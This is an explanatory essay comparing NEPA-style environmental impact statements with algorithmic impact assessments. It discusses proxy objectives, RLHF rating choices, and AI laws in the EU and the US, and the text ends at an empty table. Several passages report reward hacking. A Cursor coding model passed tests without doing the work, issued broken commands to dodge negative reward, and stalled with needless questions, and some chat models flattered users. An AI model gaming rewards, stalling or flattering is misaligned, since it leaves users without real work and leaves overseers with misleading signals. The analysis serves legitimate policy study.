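# Can mandated impact assessment reveal what AI objectives leave out?

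## What an environmental impact statement is and why AI policy borrowed it

An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a written study of the damage a proposed project may do to its surroundings. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires United States agencies to prepare one before they approve a major project with significant environmental effects. It was the first law of its kind, and many countries have since copied it. In the past decade or so, legal scholars and researchers have proposed an equivalent for software, called an algorithmic impact assessment. Before an organisation uses an automated system on people, it would study what the system may do to them and, in most versions, publish the results.

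### The problem NEPA addressed

By the late 1960s, many Americans saw their own government as a cause of environmental damage. In *Environmental Impact Assessment*, Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) trace the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to the agencies in charge of water projects, highways and energy facilities, which seemed eager to build without limit and whose mission statements did not oblige them to account for the harm. A dam agency could cause harm without any ill will, because its mission covered the water and power it delivered but not the valley its reservoir flooded. NEPA gave every federal agency a duty beyond its mission. By the 1990s, specialists took "environment" to mean every effect that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out, although in practice many studies covered only physical and biological effects.

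An AI system can go wrong in much the same way. Engineers train or tune it to increase one measured quantity, its objective, such as a reward score or the time people spend in an app. The objective is usually a proxy, a stand-in for what people care about. A recommender system, for example, chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. If engineers tune it only to increase time in the app, the tuning takes no account of a teenager's lost sleep, which is an omitted value, as the valley was for the dam builders. Unlike an official, who could look at the valley and reconsider, a training procedure only pushes the system towards its objective. An impact assessment therefore has to influence the people who choose the objective and decide whether to release the system.

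### The procedure, followed through one project

Suppose a state wants federal money for a bypass around a small town, and the cheapest route crosses a marsh. The federal highway agency first checks whether NEPA applies. NEPA generally covers projects that need a federal permit, use federal money or affect federal land, so it can apply to private companies too. The bypass qualifies because it would use federal money.

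The agency then picks one of three levels of study. The lightest is a categorical exclusion, which exempts a whole class of actions in advance because they do not normally do significant harm. The Council on Environmental Quality's *A Citizen's Guide to NEPA* (2021) lists rebuilding hiking trails and installing energy-efficient lighting as examples. Even for these actions, the agency must check for extraordinary circumstances that could rule out the exclusion, such as effects on wetlands or endangered species.

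The next step is the environmental assessment, a shorter study of the likely effects and the alternatives, used to decide whether the harm is "significant". If it is, the agency must write a full statement. Otherwise, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the process stops. If the assessment shows that the road's embankment would cut off water to half the marsh, for example, the state could offer to put the road on a low viaduct. If that brings the harm below the threshold for significance, the agency can issue a mitigated finding of no significant impact and skip the full statement.

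The law professor A. Michael Froomkin describes a long dispute over this shortcut in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015). Critics say it evades the law, while defenders count it as the law's real success because developers redesign their projects early to avoid the cost and delay of a full study. Froomkin adds that agencies follow up too rarely to show whether the promised changes work, or in many cases whether anyone makes them. The shortcut matters because so few projects go on to a full statement. Froomkin estimates perhaps one full statement for every hundred projects that reach the assessment stage. The Council on Environmental Quality speaks of thousands of assessments and hundreds of statements a year, which suggests a somewhat larger but still small share.

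If the state finds the viaduct too expensive, the agency must prepare the third and most detailed study, the environmental impact statement. It publishes a notice and begins scoping, the step in which it decides which effects the study will examine. Other agencies, organisations and residents can contribute. A farmer might point out that the marsh holds back floodwater, which an engineer from out of town could easily miss.

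A draft follows. The statute lists what it must contain:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- any harm that the agency could not avoid if the project went ahead
- alternatives to the project
- the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitment of resources

The alternatives for the bypass might include a northern route, a wider version of the existing road, and no new road. The rules that long governed the process required the agency to consider building no new road and to name the alternative it preferred.

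The public and other agencies then comment on the draft. The agency does not have to follow their comments, but it must answer opposing views in the final statement. It announces its choice in a record of decision. Opponents can still sue in federal court, arguing that the study was incomplete or inadequate. NEPA carries no fines, so if they win, the court typically orders the agency to reconsider and redo the study, which usually means a long delay.

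NEPA requires the agency to consider the harm to the marsh but not to avoid it, a reading the Supreme Court has repeatedly confirmed. Froomkin gives the extreme example of a plan to poison a neighbourhood, which could in theory pass if its sponsors described the poisoning thoroughly enough.

Much of this sequence comes from rules issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office created by NEPA. The Trump administration rescinded the government-wide rules in 2025, as *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne) explains. Agencies now work from the statute, court decisions and their own procedures, several of which they are rewriting. Congress may change the process again. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that senators voted 73 to 25 in November 2026 to take up a bill affecting reviews under NEPA and other environmental laws. Critics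 fear the bill would shorten reviews and narrow access to the courts at the environment's expense. The Senate later passed it, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). AI policy borrowed the procedure set out in the 1978 rules, which stood almost unchanged for forty years.

### How the idea spread

Many American states passed "little NEPAs" of their own. By the early 1990s more than 40 countries had assessment programmes, as Ortolano and Shepherd record, and aid agencies often demanded studies in countries that had none. Countries copied NEPA's wording more easily than the means of enforcing it. The Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos adopted language close to NEPA's, but the economic ministries obstructed the programme once the environmental agency tried to influence their decisions. In Kenya, development ministries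 resisted, so the environmental unit could promote assessment only for private industrial projects unconnected to those ministries. American agencies faced unusual outside pressure by comparison, because advocacy groups sued often and freedom-of-information laws gave citizens fairly easy access to official files.

The method also spread to other subjects. A 2002 law requires US agencies to assess the privacy risks of information systems that hold personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Other versions cover human rights, equality in British public bodies and, in several American states, the racial effects of sentencing laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) traces algorithmic impact assessments to both environmental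 and data protection assessments. When Moss, Metcalf and colleagues surveyed the field in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021), the idea was gaining support among governments and company boards, and Canada had already put a version into practice.

Some of these copies kept the study but dropped the outside pressure. Froomkin points out that nobody has a right to demand a correction to an American privacy assessment, however inept it is. European data protection assessments have no built-in review by outside researchers, and organisations don't have to publish them. Three early proposals for surveillance and algorithms were meant to restore the outside pressure.

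### Three proposals for surveillance and algorithms

Froomkin's proposal came first, in 2015, and concerned mass surveillance. He compared surveillance to pollution because whoever collects the data benefits without having to count the harm to the people being watched. Public bodies, and ideally private firms, would have to publish a Privacy Impact Notice before starting any large project that might significantly affect privacy. As under NEPA, people could sue over an incomplete notice, and classes of harmless projects would be exempt. Froomkin also wanted continuing reports, at least once a year, because surveillance technology changes quickly and separate datasets can reveal more when linked.

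Froomkin expected the notices mainly to produce knowledge. Firms and governments have strong reasons to measure and advertise the benefits of surveillance, but lost privacy has no standard unit, so without intervention the benefits prevail. Froomkin conceded that few citizens would read the notices, but he expected that journalists and advocacy groups would, and that the prospect of bad publicity might restrain the worst projects. One of his examples was Seattle, where police used a $2.6 million federal grant to install 160 wireless access points, capable of tracking phones, without consulting the public. He also accepted that notices would protect privacy less than European data law does, but hoped they would supply the evidence for stronger rules later.

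The legal scholar Andrew Selbst applied the model to predictive policing, in which police departments use data mining to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2018) argues that such systems can send more officers to neighbourhoods where past policing produced more recorded crime, and so lead to still more arrests of people of colour without anyone intending it. The benefits were also uncertain, since rigorous evaluations in Chicago and Shreveport had found no advantage over ordinary policing. A department concerned only with crime control has little reason to spend money finding out about discrimination, just as the dam agencies had little reason to study the harm to their valleys.

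Selbst proposed an "algorithmic impact statement", which the department would complete before committing any money. It would compare reasonable alternative designs, such as ones with different data, input variables or quantities to predict, and measure the effectiveness and racial effects of each. The department would not have to explain why an algorithm produced a disparity, which may be impossible, as long as it measured the disparity. It would also have to consider buying nothing and look for ways to reduce the harm. Chicago had planned to offer social services to the people on its list of those at high risk of involvement in shootings. Selbst thought this would have been a good example of reducing harm, but the city used the list for extra surveillance instead. The public would comment on the statement's scope and then on the draft.

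Selbst wanted to go beyond NEPA on one point by letting judges examine the department's choice as well as its paperwork, though with some deference, since they have no agreed standard of fairness to apply. Even with this review, he thought the statement might not stop a department determined to discriminate, but legislators would at least learn how large the problem was.

The third proposal came from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation concerned with the social effects of AI. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea from police to public agencies in general. Before buying a system, an agency would publish its definition of an "automated decision system", list the systems it had or planned to acquire, assess each for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and propose how outside researchers could examine the systems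 in use. People could comment and then challenge a poor assessment, if necessary in court. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

Timing was central to this design. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse only after journalists exposed the arrangement. Reisman and colleagues believed that an assessment before deployment would have brought more rigorous review and might have led the city to reject the system. They hoped assessments would leave agencies better informed and enable the public to dispute a system or keep it out of use, which is much more than Froomkin wanted from his notices. They also warned that, without oversight, assessment could become a formality that officials complete and then ignore.

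All three proposals relied on the record of environmental impact assessment, which can be interpreted in more than one way. Reisman and colleagues cite the view that impact statements made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public, though they accept that the statements did not solve environmental degradation. Ortolano and Shepherd, writing two decades earlier, judged that assessments had much less influence than their original supporters had hoped. The most common benefit they found was a list of suggestions for reducing a project's harm, often produced after officials had already made the important decisions.

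### Two questions to keep apart

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether an assessment reveals a harm that the people in charge had neglected with whether anyone acts on it. When Selbst returned to the subject in 2021, he drew a similar distinction between improving a system's design and producing information for the public and policymakers. He argued that assessments would improve design at private firms only where a company felt a social obligation beyond compliance. The information could make the requirement worthwhile whatever the company's motives.

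An assessment can reveal a harm without changing the decision that causes it. A company might document that its recommender system makes teenagers lose sleep and still tune it for time in the app. The requirement to assess can also reduce a harm that may never appear in a statement, as when a developer moves a road early to avoid having to prepare a full one.

Even when both seem to have happened, credit is hard to assign. In Taiwan, consultants assessing a dam on the Liwu River gave the loss of a treasured landscape a numerical rating, and opponents ridiculed the attempt. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the dam's economics, the project stopped and the area became a national park. The scenery had become part of the debate, but Ortolano and Shepherd leave open how much of the outcome was due to the assessments and how much to the protest or the revised economics.

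## How a training objective leaves values out

Anyone could read a dam agency's mission and see what it left out, but an AI system's objective is rarely so easy to look up. Engineers arrive at it through many small practical choices and seldom write down their reasons.

### How engineers set an objective

Many systems learn to predict a label, a single quantity that someone has chosen from past records. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may settle for predicting sales figures, because a pleasant manner with customers is hard to measure. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such choice, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team was working for CarCorp (a pseudonym), a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan.

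CarCorp's managers wanted to send dealers better borrowers so that the dealers would keep paying. Staff had different ideas of what "better" meant and settled on people the dealer could finance. The obvious label was the dealer's decision, but few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team turned to credit scores, but the company had these for only about a tenth of the borrowers, and only as ranges that did not line up. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, and a single cut-off at 500 also made the ranges easier to reconcile, so the team defined a good borrower as someone with a score above 500. The models did barely better than chance on scores near the cut-off, and the company eventually halted the project.

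Each step had a sensible reason, but none of the definitions covered whether the loan would help the borrower. Passi and Barocas found that data scientists and managers negotiate such definitions as they go and rarely consider ethical questions explicitly.

Testing can also fail to reveal the faults of a poor label. If engineers use arrests as a proxy for crime in both the training and test data, the test measures how well the system predicts arrests, so it cannot show where arrests and crime differ. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls the gap between the outcome experts care about and the label in the data "target variable bias", and cites many cases in systems already in use. A well-known example is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

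Companies that run feeds often choose engagement, such as clicks or watch time, as the objective because it is easy to count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a hypothetical recommender system whose designers care about four things. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out diversity and well-being.

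Chatbots usually get their objective from human ratings. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then train a second system, a reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

P(1 preferred to 0) = σ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the engineers adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Nobody has written down how much honesty or tact should count. The weights come from thousands of quick choices by raters.

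Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined how much raters' choices decide. They quote the AI company Anthropic, which largely let its raters "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the rater's choice set a priority that nobody recorded. Where the principles did not conflict, raters still picked the answer that fitted them worse in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in a Chinese dataset. Raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices, since they were not working from that list and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, but the data do not include those reasons.

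Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Deciding whom to remove is therefore another choice about values, even if it looks like data cleaning. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that designers rarely say whether raters are extending the designers' own judgement, supplying evidence or exercising an authority of their own.

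Ratings can also reward things nobody meant to include. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said in a survey they wanted from AI answers with how they rated them. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the surveyed qualities did. An assessor who only asked people about their priorities would miss this.

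### What strong optimisation does to an uncounted value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, a system will interfere with what its objective leaves out, so the omission matters. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their welfare rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

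If the system keeps improving its score until it settles at a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the system has no hostility towards the attribute, as long as it can use the resources the attribute takes up.

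A small example shows how leaving out a value can look to an outside observer. Let *a* be watch time, *b* advertising revenue and *c* users' sleep, each on a scale that starts at 0. Welfare is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of *a*, *b* or *c* adds less than the one before. Their total cannot exceed 12. The system's objective is √a + √b, which omits sleep. The system starts at (3, 3, 5), one unit below the limit, and raises *a* and *b* equally.

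| Watch time (a) | Revenue (b) | Sleep (c) | Objective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.46 | 5.70 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.74 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The system first uses the spare unit, which raises welfare from 5.70 to 5.98 without reducing anyone's sleep. After that, every gain in watch time and revenue reduces sleep. Welfare peaks at 6, when watch time, revenue and sleep are all at 4, but the objective keeps rising, so it doesn't show that welfare has started to fall. At (5, 5, 2), users have lost more than half their sleep, yet welfare is still higher than at the start. Most of the harm comes from losing the last unit of sleep, which lowers welfare from 5.69 to 4.90.

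A company that ended its trial at any of the next three rows could truthfully report that people were better off. An assessor would have to track sleep separately to see what was coming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality, but with further optimisation the model produces unusual outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

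Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the objective does not count. In the example, sleep would stay at 5 and the system would stop at (3.5, 3.5, 5), with welfare of 5.98. The other is to keep revising the objective. Once the system passes (4, 4, 4), another unit of sleep is worth more than another unit of watch time, so the designers should start counting sleep.

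A minimum standard would also work here. If the designers required sleep to stay at 3 or above, the system would end at (4.5, 4.5, 3) with welfare of 5.97, even though the objective still did not include sleep. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes something close to this for training. Developers would replace the single objective with a family of proxies, each with its own limit on acceptable loss. An impact assessment could help set those limits, but only for harms that somebody had identified and could measure.

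### How far the result holds

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the result shows less than it seems to. He explains that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee that welfare falls below any given level only if the floor of some uncounted attribute is low enough. In the example the floor is zero, so the damage has a limit. If the system had started at (1, 1, 1), where welfare is only 3, even the end point with no sleep, where welfare is 4.90, would have been an improvement.

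Neth proposes a condition that depends on where people start. Proxy optimisation will eventually leave them worse off if some uncounted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The starting point (3, 3, 5) meets the condition, because nobody can do better than 4.90 without sleep. An assessor therefore needs a baseline of the uncounted things people already have and would miss before asking what a system might add.

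The theorem also describes what happens in the long run but not how soon. A system may stay in the harmless early stage for years, or its owners may replace it before that stage ends. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) reports that reviewers liked the paper overall but questioned how far it applied to real systems. Later experiments answer part of that concern. Neth cites a study of language models in which real quality rose and then fell as the score from a simplified reward model climbed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small test worlds and concludes that such failures come from optimising proxies with capable models, rather than from particular training choices. It cites flattery by some OpenAI chat models as an example from ordinary use.

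The problem may get worse as systems become more capable. The software company Cursor trained a coding model by removing features from programs and rewarding the model when its replacement code passed the tests. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that as the model became more adept, it showed unexpected reward hacking, meaning it earned the reward without doing the intended job.

Including every value in the objective would not be enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that include everything people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant kitchen with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely. Similarly, if the objective in the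 watch-time example gave sleep a tenth of its proper weight, the system would leave 0.06 units of sleep, and welfare would end at about 5.13. An assessor who checked only whether the objective included sleep would pass this objective.

Cross and colleagues also show how an objective can match people's rankings in almost every case and still fail. In their example, an AI controls a railway junction with four possible settings and ranks three of them as people would. But it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so it chooses that setting. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these results prove only that such objectives can exist, not how often training produces them.

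An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the system must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the designers add a reward one-twentieth as large for each moment at the intermediate stage, the system earns more by staying there permanently. A company that values clicks as a step towards informing its readers could make this mistake even if its objective includes informed readers.

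### Four ways to leave a value out

Suppose a recommender system gives no weight to users' sleep. The finished system may look the same whether its designers never thought of sleep, had no way to measure it, measured it and ignored it, or knew about the harm and said nothing. An assessor needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, and each calls for a different response.

If nobody on the team thought of a value, no internal document will mention it, and even an assessor with full access to the company's files could miss it. The assessor has to ask people outside the team, as the highway agency in the earlier example learned about floodwater from a farmer. Parents or teachers may notice tired children before any engineer does. Complaints and surveys after release can also help, but only if the questions are broad enough for people to raise something new. Even then, the assessor can't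 be sure the list of values is complete.

If the designers thought of the value but did not measure it, an assessor can find evidence of this in the options they rejected. CarCorp's data scientists knew that dealers' decisions would make a better label than credit scores, and told the managers to collect more data on those decisions. A form that recorded only the final label would have missed this. Passi and Barocas drew on more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of field notes. An assessor with less time would need the team to keep a short record, as it worked, of the labels it considered and why it dropped them. The assessor could then ask for a rough measurement of the missing value, such as a survey of users' sleep.

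To find a value that the company measured but gave no weight, an assessor needs the objective with its weights and the company's list of measurements, not just a general description. China requires companies to file descriptions of their recommendation algorithms. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) cites two researchers who examined part of the filing for the social network Weibo's "hot search" list. The part they examined was so general that someone unfamiliar with the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

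Weights are harder to read in a reward model than in a formula, but researchers have built tools that help. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) infers written principles that would explain the raters' choices. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model into features that people can name and shows the weight of each, such as a feature that responds to guidance and support and adds to the score. Both tools show what the ratings or the reward model contain, so the assessor still has to notice what is absent. The assessor could check more directly by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the value at issue, for example by including or omitting advice to stop scrolling and go to bed, and seeing whether the score changes. All of these methods require access to the ratings or the reward model, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

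When people in a company know about a harm and keep quiet, the company's own assessment is unlikely to reveal it. The evidence is in internal research and messages, so an assessor needs either the power to demand them or employees who can speak safely. Mehta and colleagues point to the Facebook Files, a 2021 newspaper series based on Facebook's internal documents. They argue that supposedly "unforeseen" effects of algorithms came from deliberate design choices. A mandatory assessment could still be useful because, depending on the law that requires it, a false statement may carry penalties that silence does not.

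### Where a trained model differs from a dam

The comparison with a dam works well for the choice of an objective, but less well for what happens afterwards.

A trained model's stated objective predicts its effects much less reliably than a dam's plans predict roughly how much land the reservoir will cover. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which used a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and further training spread the habit to the rest of ChatGPT.

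OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had started training its next model, GPT-5.5, before it found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again. The habit was harmless, but an assessor who read that OpenAI was rewarding a nerdy style would have had no reason to expect it, or to look for it in models without that personality.

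Even a close reading of the reward model may not show how the finished language model behaves. On Anthropic's data, a reward model that Buyl and colleagues trained went against the agreed principles in 21.8% of cases, somewhat less often than the human raters. They then used their reward models to tune a small language model, which went against the principles in 66.1% of cases before tuning and 67.3% afterwards. The test asked the language model to choose between two answers and did not examine the answers it would have written itself.

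A dam also stays much the same once it is built, while a model can change every week or faster. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company turns users' interactions with a coding model into rewards and trains the model on them, producing a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, a yearly assessment would cover one of about 1,750 versions. New versions can also have new faults. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which summarises Cursor's account, the model learned to issue broken commands to other software to avoid a negative reward, and to put off editing code by asking needless questions.

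Mehta and colleagues object to assessments that describe a system at a single moment. They favour Reward Reports, in which designers record what they are optimising, what they expect to happen, how they use feedback and every later change. An assessor could use these reports to find out when a reward changed and what happened next. Mehta and colleagues concede that the reports do not yet track a system's performance over time, and suggest adding standard tests and a way to sort users' comments.

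A model is easier to assess than a dam in one respect. Developers can run it on thousands of test cases before release and withdraw a bad version within hours, whereas nobody can build a trial dam in the same valley or easily restore the land under a reservoir. Assessors could therefore require a small trial release first. But the trial may end while welfare is still rising, so they would need to track the uncounted values both during the trial and after the full launch.

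## Which projects and systems must be assessed, and when

Companies and agencies seldom look for harms that their own goals leave out, so a mandatory assessment depends on its trigger, the condition that requires someone to start one. Under NEPA's trigger, an agency must write a full statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment".

### How NEPA sorts projects

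The word "Federal" excludes anything that needs no federal permit, money or land, and "significantly" excludes most of what remains. Since 2023 the statute has defined a major federal action as one that the agency determines to be under substantial federal control and responsibility. The highway agency in the earlier example therefore applies the test to its own bypass. If it is too lenient and decides not to write a statement, opponents can ask a court to overturn that decision.

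Very few projects require a full environmental impact statement. In 2014 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality that about 95% of NEPA reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5% are environmental assessments and less than 1% are full statements. The figures are rough because agencies do not routinely count the two lighter kinds of review. A national laboratory has since gathered documents from all three levels into a dataset, which Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) describes as the largest available to the public, though it does not cover every review.

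These figures could mean that the system sorts projects sensibly. Writing a full statement for every rebuilt hiking trail would take staff time away from reviewing dams and highways. According to GAO, the projects that require full statements are likely to be high-profile, complex and expensive. That 1% of reviews may therefore cover far more than 1% of the harm.

The same figures could mean that harmful projects escape scrutiny. Nobody studies an excluded project individually unless an official notices something unusual about it. Congress can also create exclusions by statute, as Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created some for oil and gas development. LegiStorm's *Environmental impact statements* lists a 2009 GAO report that called for greater clarity to address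 concerns about these exclusions.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to make a project look small. If the state applied separately for each mile of its bypass, no single mile might seem significant. Other developers change the project itself to stay below the threshold, which may be a real improvement.

We cannot tell from the percentages which reading is right. To find out, someone would have to visit a random sample of excluded projects and measure the damage, which is hard when agencies do not keep a full count of them.

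### Why the starting date matters

In 1977, seven years after NEPA took effect, GAO's *The Environmental Impact Statement* examined the timing of impact statements for 29 projects. The statements had taken 31 months on average. The report concluded that they would be more useful if agencies prepared them while still planning the projects, when they could consider environmental, economic and technical factors together. GAO partly blamed the agencies' own procedures for late statements.

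The bypass shows how a late start can bias a study even if everyone is honest. Suppose the state begins its study after designing the marsh route, buying farms along it and promising the town an opening date. Switching to the northern route now means paying for a second design and more land, so the marsh route looks better than it did a year earlier. The people writing the study may also work for the people who chose the route, and are likely to recommend a few more culverts rather than a different route. Ortolano and Shepherd often found this pattern.

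A study can also start too early. Before anyone has drawn a route, nobody can predict which farms will flood.

An AI company faces a similar difficulty. It chooses an objective early, then collects data and builds tests to suit it. By the time the system is ready for release, the company has paid for the training and may have announced a date. An assessment at that point is more likely to lead the company to add a warning or a filter than to change the objective. But before training there is no finished model to test, and the system's behaviour may be hard to predict from the objective.

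For chatbots, "before training" could mean before either of two stages. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is usually the most expensive stage, and later tune it to earn high scores from a reward model. An assessment between these stages would come after much of the spending but before the raters' preferences had shaped the chatbot.

### The AI triggers now in law

The European Union's AI Act has a procedure much like NEPA's. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* sets out that the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

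No organisation has yet had to complete one of these assessments. The duties for the high-risk systems concerned were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the assessment duty is in the third section, as the European Commission's *Article 27* shows. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also made the task lighter. It lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire.

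Article 27 requires the organisation that uses a system to assess it, but that organisation has often bought the system from a developer who chose the objective. A bank can study how a credit model affects its customers but may have no say in what the model predicts. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine systems more rigorously before using them. The paper describes developers' duties as fully harmonised across the EU, which would leave member states little room to add to them.

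Colorado's 2024 AI law called for annual impact assessments of high-risk systems, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. In May 2026, after growing concern about overregulation, the governor signed a replacement that drops this requirement, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

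A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and complete an impact assessment before using them. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

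California and New York use the size of the training run instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. New York's bill originally also had a test of $100 million in computing costs, but legislators changed the bill to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on large developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York was expected to adopt the same figure, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed New York's final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk.

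None of these laws requires an assessment before training begins.

| Rule | Before release or first use | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Assessment by the organisation using the system | Update if that organisation considers the information out of date |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | No impact assessment | No impact assessment |
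| US federal memorandum | Testing and an impact assessment | Monitoring and periodic updates |
| California's SB 53 | Report before or at release | New report for a substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published risk documents and disclosures | Reports of safety incidents |

A count of operations is harder to dispute than a word like "significant", but it measures computation, which has little to do with what an objective omits. A recommender system can reach hundreds of millions of people after a much smaller training run. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) counts users instead.

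### New York City's hiring law

The federal memorandum leaves agencies to decide whether their own systems qualify. New York City has tried a similar approach with private employers since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

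The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US discrimination practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the software. It applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An employer could avoid the law without changing the software by telling recruiters to give the score no more weight than the interview.

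*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how this worked in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes looking through each employer's website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

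| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
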